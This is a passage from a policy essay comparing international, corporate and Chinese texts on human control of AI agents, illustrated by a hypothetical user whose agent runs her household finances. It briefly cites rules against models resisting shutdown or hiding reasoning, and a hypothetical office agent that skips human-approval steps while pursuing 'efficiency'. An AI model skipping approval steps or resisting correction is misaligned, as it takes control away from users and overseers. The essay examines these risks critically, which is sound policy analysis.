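The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and more than 40 governments have signed up to them. The original text included a principle headed "Human-centred values and fairness" and asked organisations to provide safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". In 2024, governments revised the heading to refer to the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and changed the safeguard to a "capacity for human agency and oversight". They also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that threatens undue harm.

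The new wording is clearer about emergencies. It may also require less in ordinary cases, since determining something means deciding it, while a person can oversee a decision that somebody else makes. The principles are recommendations, so governments face no penalty for ignoring them.

Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which a government council drew up in March 2019, come closer to addressing Ruth's situation. They hold that people must judge and decide for themselves how to use AI, and they ask for education so that people don't become over-dependent on it. The council was concerned about the kind of society that dependence produces, as well as about individual mistakes. It relied on schools and public information, and placed no duty on companies to design products that discourage dependence. That was reasonable when few people had AI they could depend on. It looks less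 adequate now that Ruth can hand over her insurance to an AI in one evening, because she could understand the danger and still have no time to read the log.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. Each state that joins must take measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy wherever the convention applies, and must provide remedies when AI violates human rights. The convention covers public authorities and private firms acting for them. For other private companies, each state may either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks in another way. A person who thinks her AI agent has eroded her autonomy would therefore depend on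 what her government had done about it.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, is the only government text discussed here that was written specifically for systems like Ruth's, though it addresses organisations that deploy them. It advises them to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and to choose points at which a person must approve its actions, above all before high-stakes or irreversible ones. It also warns that people may start approving actions out of habit, and recommends auditing whether human oversight still works. It says employers should keep training staff, who may lose basic skills once agents do the routine work. The framework is voluntary, but its advice is much more specific than "capacity for human agency", and someone could check whether a company had followed it.

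### UNESCO's answer

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* in November 2021, which member states are to apply "on a voluntary basis". Paragraph 36 accepts that people will sometimes choose to rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy", and says that "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". It also says that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability, and that as a rule people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems.

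So UNESCO would allow Ruth to let the agent decide about the rice, as long as she chose to let it. This puts the distinction between first-order and second-order decisions into an international text.

It is unclear, though, whether the clause about ceding control describes a fact or sets a rule, because it uses "remains" whereas the sentence about life and death uses "should not". As a description it is doubtful, because Ruth's agent itself judges when to consult her. If it is a rule, products that choose for themselves when to check in are at least in tension with it.

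The clause also refers to "humans" in general, so a council that hands over its housing list to a machine satisfies it without asking the tenants. The clause would be far stricter if it required the consent of the people whose affairs the machine will decide.

The phrase "limited contexts" limits each context but not the total. Ruth ceded shopping, bills and insurance, each of which is a limited context. Next year she might add the car, the children's activities and the pension, which are limited too, and no single addition would cross a boundary. The clause also doesn't mention time, so it is unclear whether deciding once, on one evening in spring, is enough or whether she should have to decide again now and then.

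"Efficacy" covers only some of the reasons people rely on software. Someone who lets software read a scan because it reads scans better than she does is concerned with the quality of the decision. Ruth's main reason is convenience, which the UNESCO text neither condemns nor discusses.

The last problem is that the paragraph holds people responsible even for decisions they no longer control. If the kitchen floods and the excess turns out to be £1,000, Ruth pays it. That may be fair, since she chose the arrangement, but being responsible for the decision doesn't give her any influence over it.

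Other paragraphs of the UNESCO recommendation fill some of these gaps. Where a decision is irreversible or hard to reverse, "final human determination should apply". People should be free to choose whether to use AI. Anyone whose rights a decision affects should be able to get the reasons and put their case to a named member of staff with the power to correct it. UNESCO also asks governments, companies and civil society to investigate how AI recommendations affect people's "decision-making autonomy". This is a sensible request, and it shows that the drafters did not know the answer in 2021.

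### What companies tell their models

AI companies have begun to publish long documents describing how their models should behave, which they use or plan to use in training. These documents probably matter more to Ruth than any of the government texts, because they shape what her agent does day to day.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model that helps someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours,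 as long as it shows her those assumptions and lets her correct them.

The Spec also warns against paternalism. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI tells the model not to decide privately what a person "really" wants. The model may point out that she could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

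That rule is attractive for a conversation but much harder for an agent to follow. For most of what Ruth delegated, such as working out what she means by "decent food", the agent has to make predictions and treat them as her decisions. The rule could still constrain the agent if it meant asking her whenever a prediction is both uncertain and important, as one about a higher excess might be. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the changes to the document in detail, complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

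He also reports a new section that requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and a note that it must not get round a prohibition by delegating to something else, which matters when agents can give work to other agents. But OpenAI has moved the principle on controlling side effects from the top level of the Spec, which nobody outside the company can override, to a level that users can override. Ruth therefore gains some control over her agent, including the power to switch off a protection.

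The Model Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company says its models don't yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against their makers' published specifications, using the developers' own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. Those models are now out of date, but the method is good because a company would find it hard to object to a test that uses its own rules and its own model as the judge.

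In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of the constitution for its Claude models. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions "within their own purview", so it can object to a user's plan for her own affairs but should generally then do as she asks. Claude may also let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so her reliance is acceptable unless she has said she wants to improve or Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't good for her.

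Ruth's rice passes that test. Her insurance is harder, because what she would endorse on reflection depends on facts she hasn't looked at. Claude has to estimate what she would endorse, and OpenAI tells its model not to mistake a similar kind of estimate for a decision. OpenAI also wants its model to consider what the user would think after reflection, so the two companies differ less than this suggests. Each still has to choose how far its model may act on its guess, and declaring respect for autonomy doesn't settle that. Beyond the individual user, Anthropic's constitution warns against giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back, and says that such decisions should wait where possible.

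Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, is expected to guide the company's own models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It bars models from resisting correction or shutdown, expanding their own goals or hiding their reasoning from reviewers. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that a model must fail a task if completing it would break a rule. If Ruth's agent could renew her insurance only by breaking a rule, it would have to let the cover lapse, although she told it never to. She might well prefer that, but she would need to hear about it quickly.

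Surprisingly for a document about human control, Microsoft's draft code of conduct leaves open whether AI should respect a user's boundaries. This was one of several questions on which Microsoft asked for public comment, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*.

### Control by whom, and over what

| Text | Who holds control | What the person may refuse or reverse | Over-reliance |
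|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2019 | Whoever is in the loop, on the loop or in command | Using the system at all | Asks employers whether they guard against it |
| AI Act | An overseer appointed by the organisation using the system | The overseer may override or stop it; the person affected may ask for an explanation | Overseers must be able to stay aware of it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation making the decision | She may contest the decision, ask for a human and withdraw consent | Not mentioned |
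| OECD, 2024 | The organisations that build and run AI | She may challenge an output that harms her | Not named |
| UNESCO, 2021 | "Humans" | She may choose not to use AI, and ask staff to review a decision | Asks for research on decision-making autonomy |
| Japan, 2019 | People, who must judge how to use AI | Using the system at all | Warns against it; relies on education |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | States that ratify | She may seek a remedy for a violation of her rights | Not named |
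| Singapore, 2026 | The deploying organisation and the staff it names | Staff approve high-stakes and irreversible actions | Recommends audits and training |
| OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI, then developers, then users | She may correct or stop the model, within limits set above her | Approaches it through "human agency" |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic, then operators, then users | Much the same | Accepts reliance she would endorse on reflection |
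| Microsoft, draft, 2026 | Microsoft, then operators, then users | Much the same | Bars large-scale manipulation |

All three companies rank the user last, below the operator (or developer), which is a business that builds a product on the company's model. This order makes sense because a model that put its user first would help Ruth defraud her insurer if she asked. But if a supermarket supplied her agent, the supermarket's instructions would usually outrank hers. Anthropic lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against them. How well this protects Ruth depends on where restricting ends and turning Claude against her begins. An agent that compares only the supermarket's own brands of rice is a borderline case.

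"Human control" also has two meanings in these documents: humanity keeping control of AI, and individuals running their own lives. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that AI should maximise "human empowerment", and they favour limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They are mainly concerned with the first meaning, and Microsoft's rules on shutdown have a similar purpose. Ruth's agent could meet all of these requirements, obey every order to stop and never hide its reasoning, while she still knew nothing about her own insurance. A company's serious commitment to human control can therefore have very little to do with whether its customers run their own lives.

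People have stronger rights to refuse and reverse decisions made by institutions than decisions made by their own software. That made sense when the machines making decisions belonged to banks and governments, and it explains why the GDPR, the oldest of these texts, still gives individuals the most protection. The GDPR's weakness is that people have to act on their rights themselves, and someone who never learns that a decision went badly won't contest it.

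The texts that name over-reliance mostly treat it as a problem among staff, and the usual remedy is training. Large companies rarely raise it in public. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (*Unmitigated?*, 2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks, including over-reliance and the loss of human agency. Five other risks, among them discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, made up more than half of the acknowledgements. An estimated 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged no AI risk. A company may manage a risk without mentioning it, and the sample left out several leading AI developers because they weren't listed on a stock exchange. Still, a company selling agents in the EU today could meet its duties under Articles 14 and 22 without ever telling a customer that she hasn't opened her log for months.

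## What does Chinese state policy mean by "people-centred" AI?

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government agencies published a policy on AI agents that fits Ruth's arrangement better than any European law. It calls for a clear distinction between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need her permission and decisions the agent may make alone, and it gives her the final say. The agencies call this approach "people-centred", a phrase that now appears in most of China's official statements on AI. It sounds like the European "human-centric", and some of the wording around it is close to UNESCO's. But the Chinese phrase has its own history, in which "people" hasn't always meant the individual user.

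### A person or the people

The phrase is 以人为本 (*yi ren wei ben*), literally "take people as the root". An early use is in the *Guanzi*, a collection of ancient writings on statecraft, in a passage advising a ruler that the state is secure if the root is in good order. The writer cares about the people, but he is advising the ruler on how to treat them.

The Communist Party took up the phrase in 2003, when its leaders under Hu Jintao called for development that put people first. The call was partly a rebuke to officials who had pursued growth figures while damaging land, health and water supplies. In 2007 the Party added Hu's doctrine to its constitution. Xi Jinping prefers 以人民为中心 (*yi renmin wei zhongxin*), "take the people as the centre", which the Party adopted as a principle of development in 2015. English translators often use "people-centred" for both Hu's phrase and Xi's.

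The extra character in Xi's version changes the meaning. 人 (*ren*) means any human being, or human beings in general, while 人民 (*renmin*), "the people", is a political body. In a 1957 speech, Mao Zedong distinguished the people from their enemies and counted everyone who supported building socialism among the people, so a person could be excluded. Since 2002, the Party's constitution has also described the Party as representing the fundamental interests of the overwhelming majority of the Chinese people.

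Suppose Ruth lived in Hangzhou, and the city wanted every household's agent to buy flood cover from a common scheme. If "people-centred" refers to individuals, the city should ask Ruth. If it refers to the residents as a group, the city should find out whether the scheme would make them better off, and if so could enrol Ruth against her wishes. And if the Party decides what the people's interests are, officials could settle the matter without asking anybody.

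The official texts on AI mostly use Hu's phrase, which is the broader of the two because it covers every human being. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) prints the Chinese beside its translation of that year's ethical code, and the same four characters appear in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), which explains the policy on agents. The phrase alone doesn't establish much about the policy, because each text also addresses the public interest, order and development.

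### From well-being to a right to refuse

China's first national statement of AI ethics doesn't use the phrase "people-centred". In June 2019 a government expert committee published eight principles, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). The committee wanted AI to raise "the common well-being of humanity" and to promote harmony between humans and machines. It also wanted AI to be "controllable", which it listed with transparency, reliability and resistance to tampering as something for engineers to improve. The only right to choose concerned personal data. The principles would have given Ruth grounds to object to an agent reading her email, but not to an agent choosing her insurance.

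The same committee went much further in its *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (September 2021; full text in AGORA). Under Article 3, everyone involved with AI should be people-centred and ensure that humans have "fully autonomous decision-making rights". People may accept or reject an AI service, and may withdraw from an interaction or stop a system at any time. Suppliers must tell users that a product contains AI and give them a simple way to leave the "AI mode" (Article 16), and those who use AI must respect other people's right not to use it (Article 19). Officials who manage AI must not misuse their power to infringe anyone's legal rights (Article 7).

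The Chinese text is at least as strong on refusing AI as the recommendation UNESCO adopted two months later. In AGORA's translation, AI remains under "meaningful human control", but CSET's version has only "human control", so AGORA's translator may have added the stricter notion.

Three things weaken the committee's provision for human decision-making rights. The passage that calls for a people-centred approach also gives "priority to the public interest", and the committee didn't explain what should happen when the public interest conflicts with an individual's refusal. The rights belong to "humans", which, as in UNESCO's wording, could mean each user or humanity as a whole. CSET also points out that the committee didn't name any means of enforcement or any punishments.

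The emphasis on user rights also suited Beijing's campaign to rein in the big technology companies, as Shen observed in the *South China Morning Post*. A right to quit an app limits the power of the company that runs it, and in 2021 the government had its own reasons to want companies like Alibaba to have less power. Those reasons don't make the right less useful to users.

Some of it is also binding law. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people refuse decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means if they have a major effect on their interests. This is similar to Article 22 of the GDPR. Since March 2022, users have also been able to switch off personalised recommendations. Like their European counterparts, these rules suit people who are subject to a machine's decisions, whereas Ruth's agent acts on her behalf.

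### The version for foreign governments

In October 2023 Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, addressed to other states. The English text on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says countries should take a people-centred approach that increases the well-being of humanity "on the premise of ensuring social security", meaning the security of society, not pensions. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* says AI must always remain under human control, and that the organisations that develop it are responsible for this. It no longer includes the right to refuse or leave an AI service. Instead, it sets out rights for states. Every country may develop and use AI whatever its social system, and suppliers must respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to.

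The difference between "humanity" and "the people" is easily lost. The ministry's text refers to "the rights and interests of humanity". *AI for good*, an Asia News Network commentary supporting the initiative, paraphrases this as the rights and interests "of the people", under the heading "AI for the People".

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 is more about building things. In an unofficial translation, Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the plan's principles as serving the people, respect for sovereignty, development, security and controllability, fairness, and open cooperation. Its 13 points cover subjects such as data centres, technical standards and help for poorer countries. Individual citizens come up mainly as people who should help spread the technology and who need better AI skills, and the plan gives nobody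 a right to refuse it. In a China Daily commentary (2025), Liu Dian argues that the principle of aligning AI with development goals "sits at the center" of the plan, which seems a fair reading.

The two diplomatic texts address other states, as does the Council of Europe's convention, so they should not be read as a retreat from the 2021 *Norms*. But a foreign reader who knew only these two texts would think that "people-centred" meant shared prosperity and national independence, and would not know that the *Norms*, written by a Chinese committee, include a right to switch an AI system off.

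### Emotional dependence

The strictest Chinese rules on a person's relationship with their own AI concern AI companions. Five agencies issued the *Interim Measures* on human-like interaction services in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures cover AI that imitates a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but exclude customer service, question-answering, study tools and work assistants.

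Providers must not pander excessively to users, encourage emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships, or use emotional manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. If a user seems dependent, the provider must remind them that they are talking to a machine. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also display how long they have been using the service. When a user asks to leave, the provider must let them go at once, without trying to keep them talking. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18, and they must give elderly users extra guidance.

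Few governments have gone this far in protecting people's capacity to decide as well as their right to. The drafters saw that a right to quit wouldn't much help someone who freely presses "continue" every evening because the product is very good at making her want to.

This protection reduces users' privacy, because a provider can't spot dependence or extreme distress without paying close attention to intimate conversations. If it detects a danger to life or a major loss of property, it must notify the user's guardian or emergency contact. The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. An order to shut the service down would hurt a large company far more.

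These rules don't apply to Ruth's agent as long as it only buys and pays for things. They might well apply if its maker gave it a warm voice and it asked about her day every evening before suggesting a new sofa.

### Clause 6

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents* on 8 May with the economic planning commission and the industry ministry. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* has a full translation. Half of the policy's 38 clauses promote agents in particular fields, from farming to the courts. The people-centred approach appears at the start of the part on security, and Clause 6, on decision-making authority, is the one relevant to Ruth.

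It calls for clear boundaries and permissions for three kinds of decision: those "reserved exclusively for users", those that require the user's authorisation and those the agent makes autonomously. Users must keep "the right to know and the ultimate decision-making authority" over what the agent does autonomously, and the agent must not exceed what the user has authorised. All of this must stay within the law, social morality and ethical norms.

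| Kind of decision | Possible example in Ruth's home | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved to the user | Borrowing against the house | Whether she may give this up if she wants to |
| Needs authorisation | Moving the home insurance | Whether one evening in spring authorises every later move |
| The agent's own | Which rice to buy | Who decided that rice belongs here |

The examples are guesses, because the agencies didn't give any. They also didn't specify who should draw the lines. Regulators might require agents to get a fresh "yes" before changing an insurance policy, which would make Ruth safer but remove part of the arrangement she chose. A developer would probably put the lines in a settings menu, and most customers would keep the default. If Ruth drew them herself, she would have to make the second-order decisions in detail, which she has so far avoided. The translation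 in Meng's *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives* introduces the three kinds with "such as", so regulators may have room to add others.

Fixed lines between categories of decision are a good idea, whoever draws them. Ruth's agent judges for itself when something deserves her attention, so it moves decisions from one category to another without telling her, which is hard to reconcile with Clause 6. UNESCO says only that the decision to cede control remains with humans, whereas the Chinese agencies want a written record of what has been ceded.

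The right to know could mean that the agent must tell Ruth what it has done, or only that she must be able to find out. Under the first reading, the agent would have to move from level 8 of the ten-level scale, where it informs her only if she asks, to level 7, where it always does. Under the second, it already complies because it keeps a log she can read, though she hasn't opened it.

"Ultimate" authority has a similar problem. Ruth can send back the rice, and she can probably undo an insurance switch if she notices in time, but not after the kitchen floods. If the agent has emailed the insurer and admitted that she left a tap running, she can't unsend the email. For acts like these, ultimate authority is meaningful only if she can use it before the agent acts. Singapore's framework is clearer here, since it recommends that a person approve anything irreversible before an agent does it.

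The rule against exceeding authorisation depends on how precise the authorisation was. Meng notes that users often give agents very vague permission, sometimes no more than access to the system. She imagines an office agent that is told to improve efficiency, so it mutes reminders and skips steps that need a person's approval. It hasn't disobeyed, and has perhaps carried out the instruction "too faithfully". If Ruth told her agent to "keep costs down", it could similarly cancel the children's swimming lessons, and it would be difficult to show that she hadn't authorised it.

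### When the agent gets it wrong

Clause 6 gives Ruth the final authority but doesn't establish whether she is also liable for the software's mistakes. Meng reports that some Chinese providers have begun to settle this in their contracts by treating the arrangement as legal agency under the Civil Code, with the user as principal, so that everything the software does counts as the user's own act.

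According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the Hangzhou Internet Court held, in China's first case about an AI system inventing information, that AI has no legal personality. That reading is therefore difficult, because something that can't be a party to anything is an odd candidate for a legal agent. The court also held that generative AI is a service and that a platform is liable only if it was at fault. If courts treat household agents the same way, Ruth would have to show that the company was careless, for instance by failing to take reasonable steps to improve accuracy or to warn her about the agent's limits. Meng thinks the law on automatic ordering and trading is still vague, and the court's reasoning may not carry over.

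Chinese judges have also had to consider how much of a machine's output belongs to the person who requested it. The Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image because the user had made enough creative choices in designing prompts and adjusting settings. Courts in Suzhou and Shanghai refused copyright where they found too little human contribution. Those cases concern authorship, not responsibility for a purchase, but they rest on the sensible idea that asking for something is a matter of degree. By the Beijing court's standard, a woman who typed "decent food" last spring would hardly have contributed enough for this week's groceries to count as her own work.

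### A policy without a start date

Some reports have overstated the legal force of the *Opinions* on agents. *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework* (Nair, 2026) described the *Opinions* and the *Interim Measures* on companions as two binding regulations that China activated on 15 July 2026. Meng gives that date only for the *Measures*, and the *Opinions* contain no start date.

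The *Opinions* are a policy document, so a customer could not sue a company for breaching Clause 6. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "implementation guidelines", and Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) also treats them as guidelines. According to Legal 500, China does not yet have dedicated regulatory rules for agents.

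The *Opinions* still matter, because Chinese ministries use such documents to tell officials and companies what to expect. Under the system sketched in Clause 11, regulators will decide where agents may operate in sensitive sectors, and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, companies will mostly assess themselves. A grocery agent would probably count as low-risk, but one that also chooses insurance and makes payments might not. Technical rules have started to follow. On 1 July the standards committee TC260 issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026).

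### "Leadership belongs to humans"

On 19 May, eleven days after the *Opinions*, TC260 published its *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*. The drafters included Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) quotes the central demand, that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans". People should keep the ability to judge, supervise, intervene and correct in important processes, so that AI doesn't excessively replace human decisions. SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) adds that providers should guarantee a right to opt out.

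The committee also warned that people who rely heavily on AI could suffer "cognitive degradation", and it advised users to treat AI as a tool that assists real life and to use it in moderation. The advice is sensible, but like Japan's principles it makes users responsible for following it. The guidelines are a voluntary reference document, and neither a company nor an inspector could measure "moderation".

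Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told Jiang and Shi that the guidelines stress that human leadership must not weaken. Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the standards institute that helped to draft them, listed job losses, responsibility for decisions and emotional dependence as growing problems, and saw new challenges to "human agency, social trust and public order". European officials would recognise most of these concerns, but they would be less likely to list human agency and public order together without mentioning that the two can conflict.

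At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for a people-centred approach to AI and asked how to ensure security "when algorithm is part of decision making" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, official English text). He warned of loss of control and wanted AI to be a trusted tool that always stays under human control. He was discussing humanity's relationship with its machines, and the speech does not mention a user's right to know, to refuse or to make the final decision. That is perhaps unsurprising in a diplomatic address, but it makes the most authoritative statement of the policy one of the least specific about individuals.

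| Document | On control | On the individual's choice | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance principles, 2019 | AI should be "controllable" | A right to choose about personal data | None |
| Ethical Norms, 2021 | Always under human control | Accept, reject, withdraw, stop | No penalties |
| Global Initiative, 2023 | Always under human control | None; rights for states | Diplomatic proposal |
| Global Action Plan, 2025 | Secure and controllable | None | Diplomatic proposal |
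| Measures on companions, April 2026 | Providers must not control users' psychology | Leave at once | Binding since 15 July 2026 |
| Opinions on agents, May 2026 | Lines between three kinds of decision | Right to know; final say | Policy document |
| TC260 guidelines, May 2026 | Leadership belongs to humans | Opt out | Voluntary |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Always under human control | None | Political direction |

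### The case for the policy

Defenders of the Chinese approach can argue that a right to choose does little for someone facing a large company alone. Users don't negotiate the terms of a companion app, and a lonely teenager can't be expected to protect themselves from one. Only a government can forbid virtual partners for children, and China's has done so. The 2021 *Norms* call for alternatives for vulnerable groups and a fair share of the benefits for everyone, and the TC260 guidelines include a principle against monopolies.

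Workers have also gained some protection. Legal 500 describes an employer that dismissed staff because AI could do their jobs, and argued that this was a "major change in objective circumstances", a lawful ground for dismissal in China. The labour arbitration tribunal rejected the argument because the employer had chosen to bring in AI, so the change was not outside its control. This reasoning is useful well beyond China, since people often blame technology for decisions they made themselves.

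The Chinese government has long held that subsistence and development are the most basic human rights. This supports a serious argument that European critics with good doctors nearby should be slow to dismiss. An agent that gives a village without a doctor some idea of what a scan shows, or gives a disabled man who lives alone affordable help, probably does more for people's control over their own lives than a settings menu would. The *Opinions* ask for both kinds of agent.

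The argument does have a gap, because well-being and control are different things. The man could be much better off with his agent and have no say in what it does. Better services are a reason to offer him the agent, but not to leave him without a way to correct it.

### Control by whom?

The main criticism from outside China is that "human control" there ends up as state control. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the July speech, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, notes that "controllable" (可控) has been a constant theme of Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. But she regards Xi's mention of loss of control as new, and she points to an essay in the Party's leading theory journal that suggests a wider notion of human control, including preserving people's judgement and power. The essay is probably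 Wen (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a tool of humans").

The rules support part of the criticism. In the *Measures* on companions, the ban on emotional manipulation shares an article with bans on content that incites subversion, violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. According to Legal 500, the AI that must go to outside experts for ethical review includes any model able to mobilise public opinion. This category suggests that strengthening people's capacity to act on their own reasons is not the only aim, because mobilising opinion is how citizens act together.

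Clause 5 of the *Opinions* requires an agent's behaviour to fit "mainstream societal values", and Clause 6 limits the user's authority to what the law and social morality allow. Every country sets such limits, and a British agent shouldn't buy Ruth heroin even if she has the final say. But China's limits restrict more. An agent there could give her complete control over her choice of rice and insurance and still refuse to find her a book about the Tiananmen protests of 1989.

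The other difficulty is who counts as the "user". The *Opinions* encourage agents for courts, policing, administrative approvals and "public opinion guidance". CSET's translation of a guide for Chinese government offices, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, shows the internet regulator encouraging officials to use AI to make surveillance more effective, among other things. When an official uses an agent to process a permit, the official is the user, so Clause 6 protects the official's right to know and final say, not the applicant's. The applicant does have some protection under the Personal Information Protection Law, which in principle also covers state bodies. But when a state body breaks that law, mostly other officials are responsible for correcting it, and the Party leads the courts.

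Johanna Costigan, writing in the same forum, doubts that China would put its promises of diversity ahead of its political preferences. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data to depend less on China's. She thinks Beijing's respect for other cultures in AI is unlikely to extend to this project.

The critics are right about the state, but "control rests with the state" oversimplifies the policy as a whole. Against a company, a Chinese user of a companion app has some rights that a British user lacks. A person dealing with a government agent has much less to rely on. The European texts also limit companies and leave gaps for governments, and the AI Act doesn't apply to national security. The main difference is in how people can challenge a decision. The woman in the SCHUFA case took a powerful institution to a court that was independent of it, and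 won. Another difference is that the EU's expert group defined human-centric AI by fundamental rights, which a government can't override simply by citing the general good, whereas the 2021 *Norms* give the public interest priority.

Many Chinese experts are more relaxed than American ones about the practical side of controlling AI. Geopolitechs reports their view that fears of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can set credit ceilings, restrict access and switch systems off. A £200 limit on the payment card would protect Ruth from a bad purchase above that amount, even in a month when she never looked at the log. It would not stop the purchase of a cheap policy with a large excess, because the price would be within the limit.

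### Seventy per cent

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of "next-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" by 2027. The *Opinions* are one means of reaching it. Under Clause 22, agents are to improve online shopping and bill payment, and Clause 36 encourages companies to "cultivate user markets". It is unclear how the government can promise people a right to decline this technology while setting a target for how many will accept it.

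On paper the two are compatible. A 70 per cent target leaves room for many people to refuse, and governments can promote things without forcing them on anyone. The EU also wants more people to use AI, though the AI Act sets no numerical target. The Chinese target may also be a poor measure of delegation, because it counts phones and computers as well as agents. Someone could help meet it by buying a new phone and never letting it decide anything.

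The danger is that officials could reach such a target by letting the alternatives decline, rather than by making agents so useful that most people want one. China has some experience of this. In November 2020, a video spread online of a 94-year-old woman in Hubei province whose family had to lift her up to a bank machine so it could scan her face. The same month, the State Council told public services to keep traditional channels open for older people who couldn't manage the digital ones, recognising that a right to refuse a technology is worth little without an alternative.

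The *Opinions* have no equivalent instruction. Clause 29 describes future government services that find people, instead of people having to search for them, with agents that send reminders and guide applications. This would help people who don't know what they are entitled to. But an agent would also choose which benefits they hear about, and people who opt out might hear about none. A fair test of the policy in 2027 would compare two people with the same entitlement, one who uses an agent and one who refuses, on how long they wait and how much they receive.

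Ruth would never notice the problem. She has already chosen an agent for her shopping and bills, and she likes it. In Hangzhou she would count towards the 70 per cent without any official persuading her. She would have the rights to reject, withdraw and stop, but no wish to use them.

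## Is choosing convenience an exercise of autonomy?

Ruth has no wish to cancel her agent, perhaps because she has lost nothing she values by using it, or because she has lost something and no longer minds. Philosophers of personal autonomy would disagree about her case, mainly because they have different views of what makes a wish a person's own.

### Choosing not to choose

The best case for Ruth starts from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument, in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), that choice can be a burden as well as a benefit. People have limited attention, and they often know that they lack information or are prone to mistakes, so many would rather leave decisions about their health cover or pension to an institution they trust, and some would pay to do so. Delegating a decision is itself a choice, so anyone who claims to respect people's choices has a reason to respect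 it.

In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit sort the ways people avoid decisions by when the effort falls. A rule such as "never accept an excess above £300" takes thought to set and hardly any afterwards. Picking any one of several similar products takes little thought at any stage. Delegation usually takes little thought beforehand and passes the later work to somebody else, which fairly describes Ruth's evening in spring.

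For Sunstein, whether to decide or delegate depends mostly on the costs of deciding and the costs of error. Ruth should delegate if

*E*(agent) + *D*(agent) < *E*(Ruth) + *D*(Ruth),

where *E* is the expected cost of mistakes and *D* is the cost of reaching a decision. Suppose her own choice of home insurance would on average leave her £50 a year worse off than the best policy, and would take four hours that she values at £15 each. That comes to £110. The agent's choice leaves her £70 worse off and takes £10 worth of her time, which comes to £80. She should use the agent although it chooses worse insurance than she does. In the model by Greenwood and colleagues, which compares only the errors, she would keep the job.

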